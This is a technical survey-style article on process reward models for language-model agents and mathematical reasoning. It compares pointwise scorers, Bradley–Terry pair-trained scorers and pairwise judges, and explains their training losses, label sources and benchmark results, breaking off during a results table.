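# Pairwise process reward models: comparing two candidate next steps versus scoring each step alone

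## Process reward models and the choice of the next step

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that judges the intermediate steps of an AI system's work, such as one line of a proof or one click on a web page. A second model, the policy, proposes the steps. The policy is usually a large language model, and it is called an agent when it acts in an outside environment such as a web browser. Much of the early work on PRMs was in mathematics, where researchers wanted to find the first wrong line in a solution. Since 2025 they have also built PRMs for agents that play text games and navigate websites.

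A web agent has been asked to buy the cheapest pair of black running shoes in size 42 from an online shop. It has searched the site and filtered by colour and size, and the page now lists forty pairs in order of popularity. The agent could click "Sort by price, low to high" (click A) or the first pair in the list (click B). A and B are candidates, which are possible next steps from the same state. The state is the task together with everything the agent has done and observed so far, not just the current page. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) defines it in much the same way. The agent often receives the page as an accessibility tree, a text listing of its buttons, links and fields, and answers with a short command to click, scroll or type.

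An outcome reward model, by contrast, scores only finished solutions. This is easy to set up in mathematics because an answer key supplies the labels, but a solution can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning and still score well. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI compared the two kinds of model by using each to select one of 100 solutions to each question from recent science and mathematics exams. The PRM's selections were correct 72.9% of the time, and the outcome model's 63.8%. Because the two models had been trained on different data, the team also ran a smaller comparison in which both were trained on the same solutions, and the PRM again did better.

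Web agents need judgement before each step for a more basic reason, which is that some of their actions cannot be undone. A mathematics model can write many solutions and discard most of them, but *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent that makes eight attempts at booking a flight may end up with eight non-refundable tickets. *WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wrongly submitted form, and adds that feedback at the end of a long task comes too late to guide the search for a good path. The reward model therefore has to judge click B before the agent makes it, without seeing the page it leads to.

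### Where step labels come from

Developers need examples of good and bad steps to train a PRM. The oldest source of these is human labelling. Lightman and colleagues had people label each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, using "neutral" for steps that were subtly misleading or that were valid but poor suggestions. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. On the shoe page, a labeller might well mark click A positive and click B neutral, since opening a product page does no harm but is a poor way to find the lowest price.

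Such labels are expensive. In mathematics a proof checker can now replace the labeller, though no comparable checker exists for a shopping page. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, had a model write every step of a proof both in ordinary prose and in the formal language Lean. They labelled the steps before the first failed check as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. This gave them 152,005 step labels without human annotation. The labels are noisy, however. When another model audited a sample of the flagged steps, it judged 13 of 30 to be sound in each of the two largest classes of mathematical error.

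For web agents, developers have used expert demonstrations. Kim and colleagues recorded people carrying out tasks on real websites and labeled each expert action as chosen. At the same states, they sampled five actions from various policies and labeled those that differed from the expert's as rejected. However, a different action may be just as good. For example, an expert might type a product name straight into the search box while a policy clicks on the box first, and both actions lead toward the same result. Kim and colleagues used rules to filter out such cases, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the expert on the shoe page chose A, then B becomes a rejected action, and the data record that A ranks above B but not by how much.

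Repeated completion supplies the distance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimate it by letting a model finish the solution several times from that step. The quantity behind this is the step value, or Q-value:

$$Q(s,a) = \text{expected final success if the policy takes step } a \text{ at state } s \text{ and then carries on.}$$

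Suppose the agent runs the shoe task to the end eight times after click A and succeeds six times. The estimated step value of A is 6/8 = 0.75. If it succeeds three times in eight after click B, the estimate for B is 0.375. Wang and colleagues, who also used eight completions per step, call the share of completions that succeed the soft estimate. Their hard estimate labels a step 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 if none does. They used the hard estimate for training because it fits the standard way of training a language model. In this example, it would label both clicks 1 and so would not distinguish between them.

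Step values are noisy. With eight completions, the standard error is about 0.15 on A's value of 0.75 and about 0.23 on the gap between A and B, so a gap of 0.375 could still be partly due to chance. Step values also depend on the policy that finishes the task. After click B, a capable agent may go back and sort the list, while a weak one buys the popular pair. Choudhury estimates step values for agents by running the policy through the same tasks many times and averaging the results of all runs that took the same action at the same state. This is practical in a text game, which anyone can restart. On a live shop, every run would have to return to the same page with the same history, and many runs would make real purchases.

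A label can therefore represent a step's correctness or its value, and the two can differ. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that a logically correct step does not always have the better chance of leading to a correct answer.

### Picking a step at run time

Once trained, a PRM can guide the agent while it works. At each state, the policy proposes N candidate actions, the PRM picks one, and the agent executes it. The site responds with a new page, the agent adds its action and the new observation to the state, and the process repeats. The agent makes only one attempt and never executes the rejected candidates. In the best-of-N procedure common in mathematics, by contrast, the policy produces N whole attempts and a reward model evaluates them afterwards, as *AgentPRM* (2025) describes it.

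Choudhury tested the loop on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, with 16 candidates per turn. A policy from the first round of training succeeded in 73.9% of the games on its own and in 84.3% with a PRM choosing among its candidates. The gain was smaller for the policy from the third round, from 88.1% to 91.0%, partly because there was less room for improvement. The PRM can only choose among the steps the policy proposes, so if sorting by price isn't one of them, even a perfect PRM can't select it.

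*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers also use PRM scores as rewards when training the policy. Selecting the next step at run time is the simpler use, and it shows most directly what a PRM's scores have to capture.

### Two meanings of "pairwise"

The word "pairwise" causes some confusion in this literature because it can describe either the training loss or the model's input. A pairwise loss is applied to two candidates at a time during training and penalises the model when the worse one ranks higher. The model itself need not take both candidates as input together. Zheng and colleagues list pointwise and pairwise losses as alternative ways to train the same kind of scoring function. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), which covers models that rate generated images, likewise trains on pairs of images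 but calls the resulting model pointwise because it can score one image alone. It reserves "pairwise" for models that need a second image to compare. Liu and colleagues also classify models by whether they return an independent score or a preferred candidate.

Whether to train on pairs is a separate choice from whether the finished model reads one candidate or two. Of the four possible combinations, three remain as designs, because a model that learns to pick the better of two candidates needs training data in pairs. The exception is when developers only prompt a general-purpose model and train nothing.

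A pointwise scorer learns from labels for single steps and scores one candidate at a time. On the shoe page, it takes the state with click A and returns, say, 0.71. In a separate pass, it takes the state with click B and returns 0.40. The agent makes click A because its score is higher. If the labels were step values, 0.71 is also meaningful without the comparison, as a prediction that the agent will finish the task about seven times in ten. The model of Kim and colleagues also scores one action at a time, but it uses a checklist. It breaks the task into subgoals, estimates how far the action meets each one, and averages the results into a score.

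A pair-trained scorer also takes one click per pass, like a pointwise scorer, but it is trained on preferences such as "A over B at this state". Training typically uses the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between two scores. The scorer might return 2.1 for A and 0.9 for B, but scores of 102.1 and 100.9 would have fitted that preference equally well, so 2.1 alone is not an estimate of the chance of success. The agent still makes click A, and its choices alone would not reveal whether the scorer was pair-trained or pointwise.

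A pairwise judge takes the state and both clicks as input and outputs which click is better. The judge that Zhang and colleagues built receives the task, the page, the earlier actions, and the two candidates, each with the policy's stated reason for proposing it. It writes a summary of the state, a set of weighted criteria and a comparison of the candidates, then ends with "Response 1" or "Response 2". One of their training examples resembles the shoe page. The task is to find a conference's submission page, the candidates are the links "Call for Papers" and "About", and the correct choice is "Call for Papers". On the shoe page, such a judge could write that A directly addresses the word "cheapest", while B commits to a product before any price comparison. It would then choose A without scoring either click. With more than two candidates, it needs a further procedure, such as a knockout tournament,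 to turn its pairwise verdicts into one choice.

The pair-trained scorer is therefore trained on the same data as the judge, but it scores each step alone, as the pointwise scorer does. An experiment that compares a judge with a pointwise scorer changes both the training data and whether the model sees the two steps together, so a gain for the judge could come from either change.

### Measuring the choice

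Researchers can test a PRM without running an agent at all, by giving it recorded states at which the right action is known. Zhang and colleagues assembled 1,150 such states from four web environments, each with one correct action and four rejected ones. They report two measures, following a benchmark for reward models of chat answers by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), *RMB*. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the correct action to one rejected action. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of states at which it prefers the correct action to every rejected one:

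$$\text{Acc}_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i^+ \succ a_{i,k}^-], \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{BoN}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i^+ \succ a_{i,k}^-]$$

Here n is the number of states, K = 4 is the number of rejected actions at each state, and the bracket equals 1 when the model prefers the correct action and 0 otherwise. The product makes the second measure stricter, since the model fails a state if it loses a single comparison there. How much stricter depends on how the errors are spread across states. A model with 90% pairwise accuracy has a best-of-N accuracy of 90% if it loses all four comparisons at a tenth of the states and none elsewhere, but only 60% if it never loses more than one comparison at a state.

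Pairwise accuracy and best-of-N accuracy can rank models differently. Zhang and colleagues report nearly the same pairwise accuracy for two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini (82.6%) and GPT-5 (82.1%), but their best-of-N accuracies are 56.9% and 65.5%. Best-of-N accuracy is more informative for an agent that has to choose among five clicks, though its chance level depends on the design. A scorer that assigns random numbers ranks the correct action first at one state in five, whereas a judge that flips a coin for each pair prefers the correct action in all four comparisons at only one state in sixteen.

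Both measures depend only on the order of the candidates. A pointwise scorer can reach 100% on either even if all its scores are far too high, and so can a judge that gives no scores. This seems to be enough for choosing a click, because raising every score at a state by the same amount doesn't change which is highest. Choudhury observes that developers train PRMs to predict absolute values but then use them only to rank, and suggests that an action may be easier to judge against its neighbours than on a global scale. Some teams already convert numerical scores into pairs before training, and *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results.

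The opposing view is that a comparison leaves out how good either step is. Suppose the shop has sold out of size 42, so click A is worth 0.05 and click B 0.02. The judge returns "A", as it would for 0.95 and 0.92, and the agent keeps clicking. A scorer with reliable absolute scores would show that neither click is worth making, and a developer could set a threshold below which the agent stops or asks its user. The two sides disagree about whether such cases are central or marginal, and so about whether choosing well requires knowing how good each step is or only which is better.

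## The case for scoring each step on its own

An agent facing the sold-out shop page needs an estimate of how good its best click is, and a pointwise scorer learns to predict this directly. Its training loss measures how far each step's score is from that step's label.

### Losses for single steps

When labels only mark steps as right or wrong, developers usually train with cross-entropy. If y is 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the scorer's output between 0 and 1, the loss is

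$$L_{\text{CE}} = -y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

Suppose a labeller marks click A right and click B wrong, and the scorer returns 0.71 for A and 0.40 for B. The loss is −log 0.71 ≈ 0.34 for A and −log(1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.51 for B. If the scorer had returned 0.90 for B, the loss for B would have been 2.30, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes.

The same formula accepts labels between 0 and 1. If the label for click A is 0.75, the loss is lowest when the scorer returns 0.75. Choudhury trains on estimated step values this way, and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the practice as standard.

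Squared error is the main alternative for step values. *AgentPRM* uses the form

$$L_Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(M(s,a) - \hat{Q}(s,a)\right)^2,$$

where M is the scorer's output and Q̂ the estimated step value. With the earlier estimates of 0.75 for A and 0.375 for B, scores of 0.71 and 0.40 give losses of 0.0008 and 0.0003. A score of 0.80 for B would raise its loss to 0.09.

Both losses push the score towards the average label of steps the model can't distinguish, so if the labels are unbiased estimates of step values, the score estimates the chance of success. Lee and colleagues call the squared-error version "value regression" and consider it the natural choice when the labels are already numbers.

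### Numbers, verdicts and checklists

The simplest pointwise scorer is a language model with a new last layer that outputs one number instead of the next word. A variant keeps the original layer and uses the probability of a fixed word or symbol, such as "Yes" or "+", as the score. Both need only one pass over the state and the candidate, but neither produces a reason for its score.

In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to analyze a single step in a mathematical solution in writing and then judge it "Positive" or "Negative". They first taught the policy to divide its solutions into coherent chunks, because splitting at blank lines often separates an equation from the sentence that introduces it. After each chunk, they had the policy finish the solution 16 times and took the share of correct answers as the chunk's value. They converted these values into positive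 and negative labels. They then trained the judge by reinforcement learning, giving it a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the label and 0 if it didn't.

The hard estimate labels a chunk positive after a single success, so it treats a chunk that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% the same as one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. Xiong and colleagues therefore tried two rules that also use the value of the previous chunk. One divides the new value by the old and requires the ratio to exceed a threshold. The other adds a bonus or penalty for the change in value and labels the chunk positive if the total is above zero. The ratio rule can still accept a chunk that lowers the chance of success. With the threshold of 0.8 that the team used in one experiment, the fall from 60% to 55% counts as positive because the ratio is 0.92.

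The team tested the judge on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in each of 3,500 mathematical solutions. Their best judge, built on a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 61.9, against 39.7 for a classifier trained on the same labels. Part of this gain came from the training method. Under the ratio rule, a conventionally trained classifier scored 35.7, a model trained by reinforcement learning to give its verdict without analysis scored 47.9, and the full judge scored 60.5. With a base model of 1.5 billion parameters, the corresponding scores were 24.1, 34.3 and 36.2, so writing the analysis added only about two points. Writing the analysis seems to help mainly when the underlying model already reasons well.

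Such a judge can reject a step without another step to compare it with. In one test, the policy wrote a chunk and the judge evaluated it. If the verdict was negative, the policy discarded the chunk and tried again, up to five times. This raised the 7-billion-parameter policy's average accuracy on two sets of problems from 57.4% to 63.2%. The classifier trained on the same labels reached 61.5%, less than two points below the judge, although the judge led it by 22 points on ProcessBench.

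On a web page there is often no error to find, so the scorer that Kim and colleagues built checks each action against a list of subgoals. It first writes the list from the user's instruction. The subgoals are deliberately coarse, and the examples used for training merge separate filtering actions into a single item, so that the order in which an agent sets its filters makes no difference. The scorer then takes the checklist, the page and one candidate action, writes feedback, and answers "Yes", "In Progress" or "No" for each item. The score is

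$$r(o,a) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[P_l(\text{Yes}) + 0.5\,P_l(\text{In Progress})\right],$$

where o is the observed page, L is the number of items, and each P is the probability that the model gives to that answer. At run time, the team samples five outputs for each candidate and averages their scores.

For the shoe task, the checklist might have four items: search for running shoes, apply the filters, find the cheapest pair, and buy it. The first two are complete, so each adds 1 to both clicks' totals. Suppose click A adds 0.5 for the third item and nothing for the fourth, while click B adds 0.1 for the third and 0.2 for the fourth, because opening a product page looks like a start on the purchase. The average scores are then 2.5/4 = 0.625 for A and 2.3/4 = 0.575 for B. Click A correctly scores higher, but only by 0.05, partly because the average includes two items on which the clicks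 can't differ.

The team trained this scorer to reproduce the text of the feedback and the answers, so the score comes from word probabilities rather than a separate output. Removing either the checklist or the feedback made it substantially less accurate. A smaller version trained on the same data with the Bradley–Terry loss also did worse, especially on websites unlike those in its training data. Kim and colleagues found that this version made poor use of the checklist. Their own scorer also sometimes gives a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the needed information, or includes in the checklist a filter that the site doesn't have.

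*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) uses the same scoring formula to search across pages. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, replaces the trained scorer, writing the checklist and judging the actions. At each page, the agent proposes up to three actions, scores them before executing any, and adds them to a queue that also holds unexecuted actions from earlier pages. It then selects an action from the whole queue. If that action belongs to an earlier page, the agent first retraces its path in a separate browser tab and checks that the page still matches its record. It puts off actions that can't be undone, such as submitting a form, and after executing one it no longer returns to earlier pages.

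This queue only works if a score of 0.6 means roughly the same on one page as on another. The full system completed 54.6% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a collection of simulated websites. In a smaller test on 155 tasks, adding plain tree search to an agent that already generated several actions per page lowered its success rate from 54.8% to 51.6%, a difference of five tasks. The scores alone were evidently not good enough to guide the search, since the success rate rose to 60.0% only after the team added safer backtracking and rules about each action's type and reversibility.

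The system also adds the scores of equivalent actions, so two proposals scored 0.4 each beat one scored 0.5. This is reasonable as a vote among proposals, but the sum is no longer a probability of success, because proposing the same click twice does not make it more likely to work.

### From correctness to progress

Checklists reflect a wider change from scoring a step's correctness to scoring its value. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) warns that when labels come from repeated completion, models meant to judge correctness also learn to predict success. *AgentPRM* argues that agents need such predictions because their actions are not clearly correct or incorrect. For example, an agent can undo a poor click with the back button, and it may have to leave the page where it wants to post a comment in order to log in.

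The paper, which is unrelated to Choudhury's framework of the same name, replaces correctness with promise and progress. Promise is the step value Q, the chance of success after the action. Progress is what reinforcement learning calls the advantage, the difference between that chance and the chance of success before the agent chose its action:

$$A(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

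Here V is the expected success from a state, averaged over the actions the policy might take. The second equality holds because each action in these environments has a fixed result and the only reward comes at the end, so a step has the same value as the state it leads to.

Suppose the step before the shoe page, filtering by size, had a promise of 0.5. Progress is the change in promise from the previous step, so click A, at 0.75, makes progress of +0.25, and click B, at 0.375, makes progress of −0.125. The negative sign shows that B leaves the agent worse off than before. The gap between the clicks is still 0.375 because the same 0.5 is subtracted from both, so using progress instead of promise doesn't change how candidates at one state are ranked.

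Progress has its effect through the training loss, which adds the squared error in progress to the squared error in promise. If the scorer overestimates two successive steps by 0.1 each, the promise term penalises both errors, but the progress term is zero because the change between the steps is correct. When the team removed the progress term, performance fell on all the agent tasks.

The training targets avoid much of the cost of repeated completion. The team ran the policy 16 times on each task and calculated a target for every step from the scorer's own predictions along the run:

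$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma M(s_t,a_t) - M(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat{Q}(s_t,a_t) = M(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}) + \sum_{k\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k}.$$

The reward r is zero until the last step, γ discounts later results, and λ, set to 0.95, reduces the weight of later changes in the predictions. Suppose the scorer currently predicts 0.50 for the filtering step, 0.60 for click A and 0.80 for the step after it. With γ = 1, the first two terms of the sum give click A a target of 0.50 + 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.79. The score for A rises because the prediction for the next step is higher. The final step's target is the actual outcome, which keeps the predictions tied to real success. This method also avoids having to restart runs from the middle of a task, which would be a considerable advantage on a live shop.

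In the main comparison, each scorer guided a beam search, which keeps several partial runs going at once. At the largest setting, the search considered eight candidates for each of eight runs and kept the best eight overall. The baselines were an outcome model and a process value model, which labels every step with the final result of its run. The table shows success rates in per cent for WebShop and TextCraft and average reward for BabyAI, all for a policy with 3 billion parameters.

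| Environment | Outcome model | Process value model | AgentPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (simulated online shop) | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |

On WebShop, AgentPRM's result improved from 61.0% to 76.0% as the search grew from two runs with two candidates each to the largest setting. Both baselines peaked at 59.0% at intermediate search sizes and then declined. AgentPRM's advantage almost disappeared on BabyAI. Better labels may explain much of the gain on WebShop, since a scorer trained with repeated completions reached 70.5% there, although its labels took 1.9 times as many tokens to produce. All of these models score one step at a time, so the comparison can inform what a pointwise scorer should predict, but it doesn't test whether a pairwise judge would do better.

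### What separate scores make possible

The beam search shows the main reason supporters favor pointwise scores. Its 64 candidates come from eight different states, and the scores place them all on one scale. A judge trained to compare two clicks on the same page cannot directly decide whether to continue one run or return to another. A common scale also lets an agent detect a step that sets it back. Kim and colleagues had an agent revise its action whenever the score fell below that of the previous step, and its success rate on 165 web tasks rose from 23.6% to 27.9%.

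Scoring each step alone can also take less compute. *Think Before You Score* (2026), discussing models that rate generated images, points out that a pointwise scorer needs one evaluation per candidate. Scoring five possible clicks therefore takes five calls, while comparing every pair takes ten, or twenty if the developer checks both orders. The saving depends on the comparison procedure, since a knockout tournament needs only four comparisons. It also depends on the length of each call, and five written analyses can take more compute than ten short verdicts.

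A pointwise scorer also has no order bias, because it never receives two candidates together. *Think Before You Score* raises the concern that a pairwise judge may change its preference when the order of the images is swapped. A pointwise scorer that samples a written analysis can still score the same click differently on a second run, but this variation doesn't favour whichever candidate came first.

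Finally, low scores can rule out every candidate, as on the sold-out page, if the scores are accurate in absolute terms and not just in the right order.

### When the candidates are close

The main objection to scoring each step on its own is that candidates at the same state often differ by less than the error in their scores. Suppose the true step values of two clicks are 0.75 and 0.70, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The error in the difference then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the scorer prefers the better click only about 64% of the time. Yet the scores would look fairly accurate when judged individually, with an average absolute error of 0.08. Other errors are shared by both scores, and Lee and colleagues prove under what conditions training on differences helps by removing them.

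Choudhury tested the objection by training one scorer with cross-entropy on step values and another with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs from the same runs. Policies trained with the two scorers reached similar success rates. The comparison is inconclusive because states the policy visited only once provide no pairs, which left the pairwise scorer with much less data.

Developers can reduce the error by running more completions per label, but this takes much more compute. For a step value of 0.75, the standard error falls from 0.15 with eight completions to 0.11 with 16 and 0.05 with 64. Xiong and colleagues needed about 14 days on eight A100 graphics processors to label their data with 16 completions per chunk, so 64 would take nearly two months at the same rate. More completions also can't correct for weaknesses in the model that finishes the solutions, and *SCAN* (2025) attributes the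 errors in such labels mainly to that model's limitations.

With the hard estimate, extra completions can even make the labels worse. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) defines this label as the maximum over all completions, so adding completions can turn a negative label positive but never the reverse. A step with a 5% chance of success gets a positive label about 34% of the time with eight completions and 96% of the time with 64. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that positive steps with very few successful completions behave like mislabelled ones and harm training. This reply to the objection therefore works only if the scorer learns from the share of completions that succeed.

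Progress targets, which add the change in value, raised the ProcessBench score of Xiong and colleagues' larger judge from 53.8 to 61.9 but did not improve the smaller one's. But ProcessBench tests whether a judge can find the first error in a solution, and a judge can become much better at that without becoming better at ranking two acceptable clicks. The same caution applies to the gains from written analysis.

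Another option is for the scorer to estimate its own reliability. Li and colleagues trained a PRM to predict a chance of success μ and a concentration κ, which together describe a probability distribution over the true step value. Where a standard scorer fits six successes in eight as exactly 0.75, theirs learns from how probable six successes would be under the predicted distribution. The standard deviation of that distribution is

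$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

With μ = 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.19 if κ is 4 and 0.04 if κ is 99, so two steps with the same score can have very different uncertainty. In tests on mathematical problems with images, the PRM selected one of 16 solutions and penalised uncertain steps. Average accuracy was 1.29 to 3.37 percentage points higher than with a standard PRM, depending on the base model. Li and colleagues also used the uncertainty estimates to stop sampling once the leading solution was reliably ahead, which reduced generated tokens by up to a third. On the shoe page, an agent could use these estimates to recognise that 0.75 and 0.70 are too close to separate, but it would still need another way to find the better click.

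## Scorers trained on pairs but used on single steps

When two candidate clicks have values of 0.75 and 0.70, their order may be easier to learn than either value. A scorer trained on pairs learns only from the order, but it still scores each click on its own.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. The model gives each candidate a strength equal to the exponential of its score r. The probability that a comparison favours click A over click B at state s is A's share of their combined strength:

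$$P(A \succ B \mid s) = \frac{e^{r(s,A)}}{e^{r(s,A)}+e^{r(s,B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(s,A)-r(s,B))}} = \sigma\big(r(s,A)-r(s,B)\big).$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by A's strength gives the second, and σ is the logistic function. Training should make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For a preferred candidate a⁺ and a rejected candidate a⁻, this means minimising

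$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(s,a^+)-r(s,a^-)\big).$$

Suppose the label is "A over B" and the scorer returns 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B. The difference is 0.8, so the preference probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the label were "B over A", the loss would be 1.17. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither the difference nor the loss.

In this example, the loss pushes A's score up and B's score down, with a gradient of magnitude 0.31 on each. If A's score were already 3 higher than B's, the magnitude would be only 0.05. Pairs that the scorer orders confidently and correctly therefore have little effect on training, and most of the learning comes from mistakes and near ties.

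The model also assumes that score differences add up. If A leads B by 0.8 and B leads a third click, C, by 0.8, then A leads C by 1.6, which gives a preference probability of 0.83. The scores always put the candidates in a single order, so the scorer cannot rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

The example of adding 10 generalises. A developer could add any amount b(s) to every score at a state s, with a different amount for each state, without changing the loss on pairs that share a state. The scorer therefore doesn't have to learn how promising each state is. On the shoe page, both clicks are worth much less if size 42 has sold out. Squared error penalises a scorer that misjudges the stock even if it puts the clicks in the right order, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss is unaffected by any error that shifts both scores equally. Whether this makes the choice more accurate depends on how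 much of the error the two scores share.

However, the loss does not determine b(s). Scores of 1.2 on the shoe page and 0.9 at the checkout therefore do not show which state is closer to success, and no particular score marks the point where the agent should give up.

The difference between two steps' scores reflects how consistently the labels favour one step over the other, not how much more valuable that step is. If step A wins a share p of many similar comparisons with step B, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.8 for p = 0.69. If A wins every time, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, whether A raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points or by one.

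### From a search tree to pairs

Pairs require at least two candidate steps from the same state and some evidence of which is better. Many teams get both from Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial solutions. On each iteration, the algorithm follows a path from the root, favouring steps that have done well or rarely been tried. It then adds new steps, evaluates the result and updates the average value of every step on the path. Steps with the same parent, called siblings, share the same history.

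*o1-Coder* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to turn such a tree into training data. Its policy outlines a solution in pseudocode, refines the outline, and then writes the code. The search values each of these steps by whether the finished code compiles and how many tests it passes. In the pointwise format, each record contains the question, the earlier steps, one new step and its value, and the scorer is trained with cross-entropy. In the pairwise format, each record contains two sibling steps, with the higher-valued one marked as preferred. The scorer is then trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, and its scores are left unnormalised to keep the training focused on relative preferences.

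Suppose a search from the shoe page finds values of 0.75 for click A, 0.60 for scrolling down and 0.375 for click B. The pointwise format produces three records, one for each value. The pairwise format also produces three, but they record only which action in each pair has the higher value, not the values themselves: A over scrolling, A over B, and scrolling over B.

Some of these pairs are more reliable than others. If A and B have true values of 0.75 and 0.375, and a developer estimates each from eight completions, the estimates are in the wrong order about 3% of the time, excluding ties. If the true values are 0.75 and 0.70, this happens about 39% of the time. Converting the estimates into preferences does not remove this noise, and a small estimation error produces a completely wrong label if it reverses the order.

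Because of the noise, the score difference does carry some information about the size of the gap. Over many similar pairs, the Bradley–Terry loss would favour a difference of about 3.3 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. But the difference also depends on the number of completions, so it is an unreliable guide to value. With 64 completions per click, only about a quarter of the close pairs would be in the wrong order, and the favoured difference would rise to about 1.1 even though the true gap was still 0.05.

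### Pairing the best siblings with the worst

One way to limit wrong labels is to avoid close pairs. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *rStar-Math*, a mathematics system built from small language models. They argue that even after extensive search, step values are precise enough to separate correct steps from incorrect ones, but not to identify the best of several correct steps or the worst of several incorrect ones. They think human experts also struggle with such fine distinctions.

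The policy in this system writes each step in prose together with Python code, and the search discards steps whose code fails to run. A correct final answer counts as 1 and an incorrect one as −1. At each point in a solution, the team pairs each of the two highest-valued candidate next steps with each of the two lowest-valued, which gives four pairs. The high-valued steps must lead to a correct answer and the low-valued steps to an incorrect one.

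The final step needs a different rule, because solutions with identical reasoning rarely end in different answers. For this step, the team pairs whole solutions, matching the two correct ones with the highest average values against the two incorrect ones with the lowest. The solutions in these pairs no longer share the same earlier steps. The team also drops problems whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect, since they provide no correct and incorrect solutions to pair.

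Guan and colleagues then tested whether training on pairs helped. They trained a second scorer to predict step values, using squared error and data from the same final round of search on the same problems. Each scorer guided a tree search with the same policy. The pair-trained scorer did better on all seven tests, by between 0.4 and 3.3 percentage points. It reached 89.4% on the MATH benchmark, against 88.2% for the value-trained scorer, and 65.3% on Olympiad Bench, against 62.9%. The largest gap was on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for school students, where the scores were 50.0% and 46.7%, a difference of one problem in 30.

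The consistency across tests is encouraging, but all seven results compare the same two trained models, so they are not independent. Both step scorers beat an outcome model, which reached 82.6% on MATH, by much more than they differed from each other. That comparison is less controlled because the outcome model selected among finished solutions instead of guiding a search.

Better values still produced a better pair-trained scorer. The system went through four rounds, generating new training data with the latest policy and, from the third round, the latest scorer. The team tested all four scorers with the same policy, and accuracy on MATH was 75.2% with the first, 84.1% with the second and 87.0% with the fourth. Guan and colleagues attribute the first scorer's weakness to unreliable values, because they ran only eight searches per problem in that round, compared with 16 in the next. The policy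 that generated the data also changed between those rounds, so the number of searches may not account for the whole improvement.

Training on extremes and leaving out close pairs protects the scorer from wrong labels. But at run time, a competent policy may propose several reasonable steps that are closer together than most of the training pairs. The scorer then has to apply what it learned from clear contrasts to cases like 0.75 and 0.70. Results for the whole search do not measure how well it does this.

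### Siblings in a team of agents

*MASPRM* (Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2025) applies sibling pairs to a system in which several language-model agents pass messages to one another. In one arrangement, a reader extracts the facts of a problem, a planner proposes a method, a solver carries it out and a verifier checks the result. Each step is one agent's message. The scorer takes as input the question, all the messages so far and the identity of the agent whose turn it is.

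To produce training data, the team runs 40 search simulations on each problem, considering up to three messages at each point. It scores final answers as 1 or −1 and averages the results back up the tree. It then removes duplicate messages, ranks siblings by value, and pairs those near the top with those near the bottom, ignoring ties. Without this filtering, many pairs would contain messages that differ only in formatting. It keeps at most eight pairs per tree.

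Yazdani and colleagues say they chose a ranking loss because the search uses the scorer to rank possible next messages. Training on sibling pairs therefore matches the run-time task more closely than training to predict each value does. The two members of each pair share a parent state, so they differ only in the new message.

The team also used squared error to train a scorer on the same search results. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when each scorer guided a tree search. All the agents had 1.5 billion parameters, and the scorers had 1.5 billion or 7 billion.

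| Test | 1.5B scorer, value regression | 1.5B scorer, pairs | 7B scorer, value regression | 7B scorer, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 65.5 | 69.8 | 73.3 | 82.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 44.1 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.6 | 68.8 | 74.9 | 75.2 |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 41.9 | 42.2 | 44.4 | 45.5 |

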